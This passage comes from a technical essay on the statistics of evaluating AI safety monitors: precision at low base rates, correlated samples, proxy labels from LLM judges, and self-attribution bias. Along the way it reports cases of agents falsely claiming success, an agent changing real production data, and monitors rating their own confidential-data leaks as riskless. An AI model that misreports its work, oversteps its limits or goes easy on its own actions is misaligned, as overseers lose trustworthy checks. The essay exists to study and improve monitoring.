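When bad actions are this rare, even perfect recall would raise precision only from 2.2% to 2.4%. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would take about 33,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

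Uncertainty about the false-positive rate makes the precision uncertain too. If the 0.4% came from 12 false alarms in 3,000 harmless actions, its Wilson interval would run from 0.23% to 0.70%. Even if recall were known exactly, the share of flags that are correct could be anywhere between 1% and 4%. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers could need them to read anywhere from about 26 to about 79 alarms for each real one.

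A monitor with 2% precision can still be useful. Reading 45 alarms to find one deleted database may be worth the time, though stopping an agent 45 times for each real problem may not be. But a reader who sees only "90% recall, 0.4% false positives" is unlikely to guess that 98% of the alarms are false.

The rarity of bad actions also explains why recall is usually estimated from so few of them. If one action in 10,000 is bad, a random sample of traffic would need about 100,000 actions to include ten bad ones, and someone would have to check them all. Evaluators therefore tend to construct bad cases or search for them. This leaves far fewer actions to check, but how well the sample represents real bad actions then depends on how they built it.

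### Many steps from few runs

All the calculations so far assume that cases are independent. Steps from the same agent run are not independent, because a monitor that misjudges one step is likely to misjudge nearby steps too.

Suppose each run contributes *m* steps, and the monitor's results on any two steps of the same run have correlation ρ. If one result has variance σ², the sum over a run contains *m* variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. The variance of the run's average is therefore

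(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the steps were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. Correlation multiplies this variance by the factor in square brackets, called the design effect. Dividing the number of steps by the design effect gives the number of independent steps that would give the same variance.

If an evaluation uses 20 steps from each of 20 runs, and the correlation between steps in the same run is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 400 steps then provide about as much information as 60 independent steps. If the monitor judges 90% of the steps correctly, the confidence interval is 87% to 93% when calculated from 400 independent steps, but 80% to 95% when calculated from 60.

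Collecting more steps from the same runs barely helps. Taking 100 steps from each of the 20 runs raises the total to 2,000, but raises the equivalent number of independent steps only from 60 to 65. That number can't exceed 20/0.3, or about 67, however long the runs are. Taking 400 steps from 40 runs instead of 20 would be equivalent to about 108 independent steps. By the same formula, if Khan and Khan's 35 examples came from five runs, they would be equivalent to 12 or 13 independent ones.

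A correlation of 0.3 is realistic, at least for language-model tests. For Anthropic's models on MGSM, a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of 3.5. With ten versions of each question, this implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05, so the result had about a ninth of the information that the same number of independent questions would have given.

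Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which estimates the correlation from the data by adding up the products of errors within the same cluster. Evaluators don't have to guess ρ, but they need many clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the clustered version also had poor coverage when data were scarce. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) also favour explicit statistical models, which can separate the sources of variation and estimate how hard each item is.

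With only 20 runs, the simplest safe choice is to give each run one verdict, such as whether the monitor flagged it at all, and to report an interval for 20 cases. That interval will be wide, but it won't depend on the correlation between verdicts within a run, which nobody can estimate well from so few runs.

Running a monitor several times on the same case has a similar limit, because it doesn't change which cases are in the test. A prompted language model may give a different score each time, and averaging the scores removes some of that noise. In an example by Miller where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

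### Comparing two monitors on the same cases

Evaluators often care less about a monitor's exact recall than about whether it beats another monitor. Comparing two monitors takes fewer cases if both judge the same ones, because a case that is hard for one is usually hard for the other.

Suppose monitor A catches 45 of 50 bad cases and monitor B catches 38, a difference of 14 percentage points. If the evaluator had used 50 different cases for each monitor, the usual interval for the difference would run from slightly below zero to 28 points, and B might be just as good. But they judged the same 50 cases, with these invented results:

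| | B caught | B missed |
|---|---|---|
| A caught | 37 | 8 |
| A missed | 1 | 4 |

The 41 cases on which the monitors agree don't help to choose between them. A was right on eight of the nine on which they disagree. If the monitors were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour B as A. The chance of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would then be 20/512, or 3.9%. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. Arawjo recommends a less conservative version called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and here gives 2.1%. Either way, the paired results are decent evidence that A is better.

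Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for calculating an interval around the difference between paired results. Arawjo found that an older formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives, and ran much faster. The formula adds one imaginary case to each kind of disagreement before calculating a standard error, which keeps the interval from becoming too narrow when one monitor is right in every disagreement. For these 50 cases, it gives an interval of roughly 2 to 25 points. A is probably better, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

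Many readers compare two monitors by checking whether their separate intervals overlap, and *Don't Pass@k* recommends declaring a difference only when they don't. That rule is cautious, but it ignores the pairing between the two monitors' results. Here the Wilson intervals are 79% to 96% for A and 63% to 86% for B, which overlap, so under this rule we wouldn't declare a difference.

Miller gives a formula for planning paired comparisons. To detect a true difference δ in 80% of tests, at the 5% significance level, the number of cases must be about

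n = 7.85 × (variance of the difference on one case) / δ²

In his worked example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models requires 969 questions, so he suggests at least 1,000 for new evaluations. The calculation contains an arithmetic error. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and the two sets have a correlation of 0.5, so by Miller's formula the variance of the difference is 1/12, not 1/9, and the requirement is about 730 questions. The corrected number has the same order of magnitude, and yes-or-no verdicts often need more questions.

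If two monitors disagree on a share *d* of the bad cases and their recall differs by δ, the variance of the per-case difference between them is d − δ². When they disagree on 20% of cases, detecting a 10-point difference in recall takes about 150 bad cases. Detecting a 3-point difference between monitors that disagree on 10% takes about 860. Few published tests are large enough to rank two good monitors.

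Comparing more monitors raises the chance that at least one wins a comparison by luck. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these tests, re-analyses a public comparison of several language models. After a correction for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

### What a small sample can do

Sometimes evaluators can only afford a small test. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 legal contracts whose expert labels cost an estimated $2 million. Long agent trajectories also need careful expert review, which is slow. A few dozen carefully checked cases can still settle some questions, as long as the sample is large enough to support the claim.

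One case is enough to show that a failure exists. If someone has checked the record and confirmed that a monitor let an agent delete a production database, we can conclude without a confidence interval that the monitor can miss such an action, though not how often it does. Small tests are also fairly good at finding common failures. If a monitor misses one bad action in ten, a test with 29 independent bad actions has a 95% chance of including at least one miss.

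Very large effects show up even in small samples. Suppose a monitor flags five out of five bad cases and none of five harmless ones. If its flags were unrelated to the labels, the chance that all five would land on the bad cases would be 1 in 252. These ten cases are therefore good evidence that the monitor detects something, although its recall could still be little better than 50%.

A small sample can also refute a high claim. If a vendor says that a monitor has 99% recall and it misses 3 of 10 bad cases, the claim is almost certainly false for cases of that kind. The chance of three or more misses at 99% recall is

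1 − [0.99¹⁰ + 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ + 45 × 0.01² × 0.99⁸] ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 9,000. Even two misses in ten would happen only about once in 230 tests. The reverse doesn't hold. A monitor with 80% recall would catch ten out of ten about 11% of the time, so a perfect score on ten cases does little to support a claim of 99%. Arawjo's minimum of 15 cases is sensible for software that has to produce reliable intervals automatically, but a calculation like this one is valid at any size.

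Whether a few misses refute a vendor's claim of 99% recall depends on how the evaluator found the cases. Three misses in ten bad actions chosen in advance count against the claim. Three misses found by searching through a thousand bad actions do not, because a monitor with 99% recall would miss about ten of them. The actions must also be of the kind the claim covers, and they must really be bad. If two of the three missed actions in the set of ten turned out to be harmless, the monitor would have missed one bad action in eight, which a monitor with 99% recall would do about 8% of the time.

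## What do results mean when the labels are only a proxy for the truth?

Few evaluations of monitors have someone check every action carefully enough to know whether it was bad. Most use a proxy label, which is easier to get and usually matches the truth. If bad actions are rare, a proxy that is wrong in 5% of cases can halve a good monitor's measured recall. Such a proxy can also give a flawed monitor a perfect score. A larger sample makes the measured figure more precise but doesn't correct these errors.

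### Four kinds of proxy label

The most common proxy is an LLM judge's verdict. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 LLM judges with human labels on 1,302 trajectories of web-browsing agents. Six experts labeled whether each agent had completed its task, taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, or got stuck in a loop. Every judge was wrong at least 30% of the time when it called a run successful.

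Many of the judges' errors came from accepting the agent's own account. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim. Another agent was told to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge counted this as a purchase. If judges like these supplied the labels for a test of a monitor, they would label many failures as harmless.

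Side effects are closer to what most monitors look for, and the errors in judging them were in the opposite direction. Lù and colleagues tested one judge, based on GPT-4o mini, with four different views of the web page. The experts agreed with only about 7% of its side-effect flags for each view, while its recall ranged from 32% to 76%.

How well an LLM judge does depends on the question. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labelled 200 examples of coding agents' work. LLM judges agreed strongly with the annotators about which files an agent had read and whether it had left its environment intact. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking its actions through a long log. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites an experiment in which judges found only 45% of the defects in trajectories that ended with a correct answer.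 It also cites evaluations in which judges gave nearly the same verdicts when asked twice but were still systematically biased, so asking a judge again doesn't show whether its verdict is right.

A second proxy is whether researchers inserted a failure into the trajectory. They know what they inserted and where, but the failure may be milder in context than they intended. If unedited trajectories serve as the harmless cases, some will contain the agent's own mistakes, and a monitor that catches one will be marked as raising a false alarm. Editing can also leave traces. The model that inserted failures for Apollo Research sometimes wrote a tool result without a corresponding tool call. Apollo filtered out implausible trajectories, but if any traces remain, a monitor can score well by detecting the edit instead of the failure.

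Programmatic checks, such as software tests or a comparison with a stored answer, are cheap and consistent but often too literal. For example, an agent asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city might reply in a full sentence that it is Acadia. The benchmark's rule would mark this wrong because it accepts only the park's name. Across the five benchmarks that Lù and colleagues studied, such rules marked as successful only 56% of the runs that experts considered successful. On one benchmark, an agent based on GPT-4o had a success rate of 26% according to the rules and 42% according to the experts. Using the experts' judgments instead of the rules moved it from below an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL to above it in the ranking.

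Human flags are usually the most trusted of the four, but when a second expert labelled some of the trajectories in AgentRewardBench, the two experts agreed on whether the agent had succeeded only 89% of the time. A flag may also be only a suspicion. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a review of a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders, in which a first pass raised 147 suspected problems and a second, sceptical pass confirmed 85.

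Researchers often validate a proxy by comparing it with human labels on a sample, but the result depends partly on how they score the comparison. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 between an LLM judge and a human rater. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreeing with the judge. If a rater clearly agreed with a judge on 80 of 100 cases, disagreed on 10 and found 10 ambiguous, this rule would raise the agreement rate from 80% to 90%.

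### Cases that somebody noticed

People also flag only what they notice, so a study that identifies bad actions solely from human flags measures the monitor's recall on noticeable actions. This form of verification bias affects any developer that tests a monitor on incidents its own employees flagged, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

Suppose an agent takes 100 bad actions, 40 obvious and 60 subtle. The monitor catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, so its true recall is 54%. Users report 32 of the obvious actions and 6 of the subtle ones, and only these reported actions are used to test the monitor. If the monitor does as well on reported actions as on unreported ones of the same kind, it will catch about 31 of the 38, and its measured recall will be about 81%. Every label in this test is correct, so the overestimate comes entirely from users reporting a larger share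 of the obvious actions than of the subtle ones.

The bias is worse when people choose what to check based on the monitor's alarms. If reviewers read only flagged trajectories, they can't find a bad action that the monitor missed, so measured recall is 100% by construction.

Zhang and colleagues describe an ordering agent with a built-in LLM judge and an automatic gate that passed or failed each conversation. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, so a review limited to failed conversations would have found no defects. Reviewers who read the whole batch confirmed 23 distinct defects, including problems with the cart and with order confirmation.

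The gate's verdict was also the wrong output to use as a label. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate did not use these notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Anyone who treated a pass as evidence of a sound conversation would have labelled all 125 harmless.

Reviewers can estimate how many bad actions a monitor missed by checking a random sample of the actions nobody flagged. Suppose a monitor flags 50 of 10,000 actions, and reviewers confirm that 40 of them are bad. The reviewers then check 200 of the other 9,950 actions, chosen at random, and find 2 bad ones. That rate implies about 100 missed actions, so recall is about 40 out of 140, or 29%. The estimate is rough, because the Wilson interval for 2 out of 200 corresponds to between 27 and 355 missed actions, which puts recall between 10% and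 59%. The sample still rules out the 100% recall that reviewing only the flagged actions would have suggested.

### What an imperfect reference does to recall

Suppose every action has a reference label, but some labels are wrong. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, studies the same problem in medicine, where researchers score a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes. They measure "apparent" performance, which is the new test's agreement with the older one. A monitor's apparent recall is the share of actions labelled bad that it flags.

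Let π be the base rate. The reference has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, and the monitor has true recall *m* and false-positive rate *g*. Suppose their errors are independent, so that among truly bad actions, and likewise among harmless ones, the label has no bearing on whether the monitor raises a flag. The reference then labels a share πr + (1 − π)f of all actions as bad. The monitor flags a fraction *m* of the first part and a fraction *g* of the second, so

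apparent recall = [πrm + (1 − π)fg] / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 actions are bad, and that the monitor and the reference each have a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The table compares the results when their errors are independent with the results when they make exactly the same mistakes.

| | Labelled bad by the reference | Also flagged, independent errors | Also flagged, identical errors |
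|---|---|---|---|
| 500 bad actions | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| 9,500 harmless actions | 475 | 24 | 475 |
| Total | 925 | 429 | 925 |
| Apparent recall | | 46% | 100% |

The monitor's true recall is 90% in both columns. With independent errors, its apparent recall is about half that, because more than half of the actions labelled bad are harmless and the monitor is right not to flag them. With identical errors, its 50 misses are not counted, because the reference missed the same actions, and its 475 false alarms count as catches. If the monitor copied the reference's verdict half of the time and erred independently otherwise, its apparent recall would be 73%.

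The formula can also be written as a weighted average. If λ is the reference's precision, the share of its "bad" labels that are right, then

apparent recall = λm + (1 − λ)g

The reference's own recall affects apparent recall only through λ. If a reference misses half of the bad actions but never labels a harmless one as bad, λ is 1 and apparent recall equals true recall, provided the monitor's errors are independent of the reference's. Labelling harmless actions as bad distorts apparent recall far more, especially when bad actions are rare. With the same monitor and reference, and still assuming independent errors, apparent recall is 86% if half of all actions are bad and 18% if 1% are.

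Obradović shows how to work backwards from the apparent rates to a range of possible true rates when we know the reference's error rates but nothing about how its errors relate to the new test's. For the independent column, the range for recall is 0% to 96%. At the lower end, all 429 agreements are among the 475 harmless actions that the reference mislabelled. At the upper end, all 429 are truly bad, and the monitor also catches the 50 bad actions that the reference missed.

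The range is much narrower when the reference gives no false positives. Obradović applies the method to a widely used rapid test for COVID-19, which its developers had scored against laboratory PCR tests. In the final results, the rapid test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections. If the PCR test never gives a false positive but misses 10% of infections, as Obradović assumes, the rapid test's true miss rate is between 20% and 23.9%. The true rate is higher because the rapid test was rarely positive when the PCR test was negative, so it must have missed most of the infections that the PCR test missed. The study had counted those infected people as healthy.

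Label errors can raise or lower a monitor's score, but errors that the monitor shares with the labels raise it. A monitor and an LLM judge can easily share errors because they may read the same trajectory, with the same details missing and the same false claim of success from the agent. A high score against a judge's labels is therefore weaker evidence than the same score against labels from a source that fails in different ways.

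### Sixteen judges and a reference made by models

In a large and careful study from July 2026, Apollo Research scored monitors against labels produced by models. It had 16 language models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 trajectories of coding agents, on a scale from 1 to 10. The trajectories began as real coding sessions, into which an LLM inserted a failure of one of five types: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions, or broader safety and security problems. Each model was told which type to grade but not what had been inserted, where, or how severe it was meant to be.

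The reference severities came from a longer process in which several models, given the details of the inserted failure, scored, reviewed and corrected each trajectory in stages. Apollo adjusted this pipeline until it matched the researchers' intuitions in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand.

Telling the pipeline about the insertion makes its labels better than one more judge's opinion, because it is unlikely to overlook a failure it has been told about. It can still misjudge how serious the failure is. The researchers' agreement with 99 out of 100 labels is weaker evidence than it looks. The Wilson interval runs from 95% to 99.8%, and at the lower end the researchers would disagree with about 160 of the 2,904 labels. Adjusting a pipeline until it passes a check also tends to make the final result too favourable, unless the final check uses new cases. Apollo doesn't say whether the last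 hundred cases were new, or whether the reviewers chose their own scores before seeing the pipeline's.

Apollo measured agreement mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the trajectories in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Of all the single judges, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed most with the reference, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it agreed even more with another Claude model, Sonnet 5, at 0.93.

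If the reference were the truth and the two models' errors were unrelated, we would expect the models' correlation with each other to be roughly the product of their correlations with the reference, which is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The observed correlation is 0.93, so the models share something that the reference doesn't capture. They might have the same blind spots, or both be right where the reference is wrong. We can't tell which from the correlations alone.

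Apollo also subtracted each model's score from the reference score and correlated the resulting residuals between models. The correlations reached 0.78 within the Claude family and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Errors in the reference could explain part of this correlation. If the reference score for a trajectory is two points too high, every judge's residual on that trajectory rises by two, so even unrelated judges will seem to make the same errors. But a faulty reference would affect all pairs of judges, and Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern. The Claude and GPT results are therefore good evidence that models from the same developer judge alike.

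In one of Apollo's examples, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline and changed real data. The reference severity was 8, and the researchers considered 7 or 8 justifiable. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 both gave it a 5, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both gave it a 7. With an alarm for scores above 6, both Claude models would have missed the incident, so adding the second to the first would not have helped. If a Claude model had supplied the reference label, the Claude monitors would have been marked correct.

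Apollo lists this kind of circularity as the study's most important caveat. It doesn't name the models in the pipeline, so readers can't tell whether some judges were graded partly by themselves or by closely related models, which might favour them. Apollo advises reading the results as relative. Even the ranking of judges depends on how the pipeline rates severity, though that alone is unlikely to explain large gaps between judges. The study is weakest on catastrophic failures, since only 45 trajectories had a severity of 10.

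The best groups of two or three models in the study always included models from different developers, as one would expect if models from the same developer share errors. A trio from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reached a correlation of 0.92. Apollo chose the best groups using the same data it scored them on, so it calls these results an upper limit on the benefit. Using models from different developers is a sensible precaution for reference labels too, but it can't remove errors that all the models share.

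### Correcting for the judge's errors

If trusted humans label some of the cases that the judge has labelled, we can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978. Let θ be the true share of bad actions and *p* the share that the judge calls bad. The judge correctly labels a fraction q₁ of bad actions and a fraction q₀ of harmless ones. Then

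p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If a judge correctly labels 90% of bad actions (q₁ = 0.90) and 95% of good actions (q₀ = 0.95), and it calls 9.25% of all actions bad, the implied true share of bad actions is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5%.

The uncertainty has three sources, the judged cases and the two error rates. If the judge labelled *n* cases and the humans found m₁ bad and m₀ harmless cases in the calibration set, the variance of the estimate is approximately

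[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Judging more cases shrinks only the first term. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with q₀ = 0.7 and q₁ = 0.9, using 1,000 judged cases and 200 calibration cases. Their 95% intervals, which also include small adjustments for limited data, contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few values of θ where the two kinds of error cancel.

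An evaluator can estimate a monitor's recall by using the formula to estimate how many bad actions are among the flagged actions and how many are among the unflagged ones. In the example with independent errors, the monitor flags 925 actions and the judge calls 46.4% of them bad. The formula corrects this to 48.6%, or 450 actions. Among the 9,075 unflagged actions, the judge calls 5.47% bad, which the formula corrects to 0.55%, or 50 actions. The estimated recall is therefore 450 out of 500, or 90%, which matches the monitor's true recall.

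This works only because the judge's errors are independent of the monitor's, meaning that its error rates are the same for flagged and unflagged actions. If the judge instead makes the same errors as the monitor, it calls all of the flagged actions bad and none of the unflagged ones. The formula then gives estimates that 112% of flagged actions and −6% of unflagged actions are bad. Estimates this far outside the possible range are a warning that the assumption has failed. If the evaluator cuts them off at 100% and 0%, the monitor again appears to have perfect recall.

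The calculation is also very sensitive to the judge's estimated false-positive rate when bad actions are rare. Among unflagged actions, it subtracts a false-positive rate of 5% from a judged rate of 5.47%. The estimated recall would have been 81.5% if the calibration set had given a false-positive rate of 4.5%, and 100% if it had given 5.5%. Measuring a 5% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 harmless cases with human labels, and few evaluators who can get that many labels need a judge.

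An alternative to correcting a judge's verdicts is to skip the judge and have humans label a random sample. Lee and colleagues compare the two methods, assuming the same number of human labels and unlimited judge verdicts. By their formula, correcting a judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case beats using human labels alone only if the true share is between about 17% and 83%. For a share of 5%, the judge would have to be right about 96% of the time. None of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough for correction to beat human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, one judge was.

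### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction, prediction-powered inference, starts with the judge's average over all the cases. It then adds the average difference between human and judge on a random sample that both have labelled:

estimate = (judge's average on all cases) + (average of human minus judge on the sample)

If the judge is too harsh, the second term is negative and lowers the estimate. A refined version called PPI++ weights the judge's verdicts according to how closely they follow the human labels. If the verdicts carry no information, their weight is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

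GLIDE is a software library for making such estimates. Its *Case Study* applies these methods to R-Judge, a set of 568 agent trajectories that experts have labelled safe or unsafe. The experts called 52.5% of the trajectories unsafe, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, as judge, called 65.5% unsafe. A 90% interval based only on the judge's verdicts would be narrow, from about 62% to 69%, and would exclude the experts' figure.

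The case study then hid all but 100 of the expert labels and tried to recover the 52.5%, repeating the experiment with 1,000 different random samples. The combined methods gave intervals that contained the true figure about as often as they should. The most efficient method divided the trajectories by application, such as finance or programming, and sampled more heavily where the judge's verdicts varied most. On average, its estimate from 100 expert labels was as precise as one from 157 expert labels alone. This is close to the theoretical gain from an unlimited supply of judge verdicts, which is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between judge and human. Here ρ was 0.59, which gives 1.54.

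A gain of half is useful but modest, and it comes from a benchmark where about half of the cases are bad, which suits the method. In real traffic, 100 randomly chosen actions might include no bad ones. Evaluators can then sample suspicious actions more heavily and weight each human label by one over the chance that its case was chosen. The earlier check of 50 flagged and 200 unflagged actions is a simple example, in which each flagged action counts once and each unflagged one counts about 50 times.

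### When correction fails

Both corrections depend on a judge with some skill, enough human labels, and labelled cases that resemble the rest, though to different degrees.

The first formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, a quantity called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the judged rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. In the extreme case of the ordering agent's gate, which flagged nothing, recall and the false-positive rate were both zero, so the formula gives 0/0. No adjustment can recover the number of defects from that gate's verdicts. Prediction-powered inference handles a poor judge better because it can ignore a useless one, but its estimate is then no better than one from the human labels alone.

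A small calibration set creates a similar problem even if the judge is good. If a judge is right on 9 of 10 bad cases and 9 of 10 harmless ones, its estimated J is 0.8. But the Wilson interval for each rate reaches down to 60%, and if both rates were that low, J would be 0.2. An evaluator who treats the measured rates as exact will report far too narrow an interval for the corrected figure.

The hardest failure to detect is a calibration set whose cases differ from the ones being judged. This often happens when researchers calibrate a judge once and reuse the result for several models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that any difference in how well the judge grades each model becomes bias, which the correction enlarges by dividing it by J. In a comparison on multiple-choice biology questions, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen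 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with a shared calibration set put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 that excluded the true difference.

Calculating the judge's J separately for each model would have revealed a warning sign, since it was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers but 0.38 for Qwen's. Calibrating separately for each model with the same formula removed the false confidence but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overestimated its size, at 15 points. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a more favourable estimator.

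The same thing happens with agents when a developer updates one and keeps the old calibration. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied 35 coding agents and found that reusing the old version's error rates raised the error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase is noise, because dividing by a small J also magnifies chance errors in the calibration. But the judges' errors did change with the agent. Judges were more likely to accept a failed patch from a more capable agent, even on the same task.

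Li counted a patch as failed if it didn't pass the project's tests, which is only a proxy for whether the patch was correct. The tests may have rejected some correct patches from the better agents, in which case the judges were right to accept them. Li used another language model to check a sample of the disagreements, and independent human review is still to come.

Trajectories can also differ in simpler ways, such as length. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of the AgentRewardBench data, which it did not rerun. In that analysis, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause of the difference, but if the pattern holds, error rates measured on short trajectories don't apply to long ones.

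One response is to estimate the judge's errors separately for each type of trajectory, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated trajectories into 48 types by length, kind of task and number of tool calls. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the trajectories to be judged belonged to a type with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. Even with 4,800 labels, the corrected success rates were off by an average of 7.7 percentage points. When humans instead labelled a random 12% of the trajectories being judged, the average error was about 2 percentage points. The data were partly synthetic, so the sizes of these errors may not carry over to other evaluations. The reason for the advantage does carry over, because a random sample of the cases being judged can't differ systematically from them, whatever the judge's errors depend on.

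Lee and colleagues point out that their estimate remains sound when the calibration set has a different share of bad cases than the data being evaluated, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference is biased under those conditions. The difference matters when researchers deliberately fill the calibration set with bad cases. But constructed bad cases may be easier or harder to judge than real ones, and then neither method is reliable.

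All of these corrections move the result towards the human labels, which have errors of their own. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) studied people labelling medical images with help from AI, and scored the same decisions against both the original labels and those of an independent panel of radiologists. More extraverted annotators were less accurate when scored against the original labels, and the association was statistically significant. It changed sign and was no longer significant when the panel's labels were used.

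## What goes wrong when a model judges its own work?

Developers often check an agent's work with the model that did it, or with another from the same family, because that model is already running. A model may grade the quality of its own output, as Gemma did in Khan and Khan's study. It may monitor its own actions, for example by deciding whether a command it has just proposed is safe to run. Or it may grade another model in its family, such as a smaller one from the same developer's series.

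Two biases can affect the results when a model judges its own work. Self-preference is a tendency to favour one's own output over another model's, and researchers test for it by having a judge compare two outputs. A model that writes better code than its rivals may seem to have this bias when it is only judging correctly. Self-attribution bias is a tendency to rate the same action more favourably when it appears as one's own, and researchers test for it by showing a judge one action in two settings. Code quality can't explain a change in rating here, because the judge sees the same patch at different places in the conversation.

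### One action in two places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (the paper lists eleven) on coding and computer-use tasks. They compared three ways of asking a model to rate an action. In the baseline, the action appears in a user message in a new conversation, with nothing to suggest who produced it. In the previous-turn format, the action is in the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

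In one task, models wrote patches for real software issues from the SWE-bench benchmark and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Khullar and colleagues chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common, and counted a patch as correct if it passed the project's tests. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Given one passing and one failing patch, it would rank them wrongly about once in 100 times in a fresh context and about 11 times in the same-turn format, where it rated each patch in the response that contained it.

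AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it wouldn't have changed if GPT-5 had added the same bonus to every patch's score. It fell because failing patches gained more than passing ones. But even a uniform bonus can let bad patches through if the monitor uses a fixed threshold. If a developer blocks patches rated below 6 and every rating rises by two points, a bad patch that would have scored 4 is accepted, although AUROC is unchanged.

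For another coding task, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that seemed to come from the project's maintainers and asked for insecure features. They kept only the patches in which the model had added those features, so a good reviewer should reject them all. In one setting, the monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the monitor's own work.

Some of the largest changes in risk ratings came in a simulated office, where an assistant with access to email could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. In the computer-use tasks, reversals in the opposite direction, where the model rated an action as riskier when it was its own, were five to ten times rarer.

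Every model showed the bias on at least one task, but not on every task. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it rated a patch's risk made no consistent difference. Naming an author in the prompt also made little difference. In a fresh context, Khullar and colleagues told each model that it had written an insecure patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Most of the bias came from the structure of the conversation, but its cause is still unknown.

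*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding about stated authorship. Ten models chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 and then rated one another's choices from 1 to 7. The same choices scored about 0.4 points higher on average when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled "another language model", whoever had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label.

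The two results are similar in size relative to their scales. A change of 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of a stated author weak because the format of the conversation had a much larger effect. The tasks also differ, since a security flaw usually has a correct rating and a set of story ingredients does not. An evaluator can avoid the effect of a stated author by leaving the author out of the prompt.

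### Why a test on fixed examples hides the bias

Most developers test monitors on a fixed set of trajectories, which they have to label only once and can use to compare monitors on the same cases. But when a model monitors itself, this test is off-policy, because the model judges trajectories it didn't generate. In deployment, it judges what it has just generated, which is on-policy.

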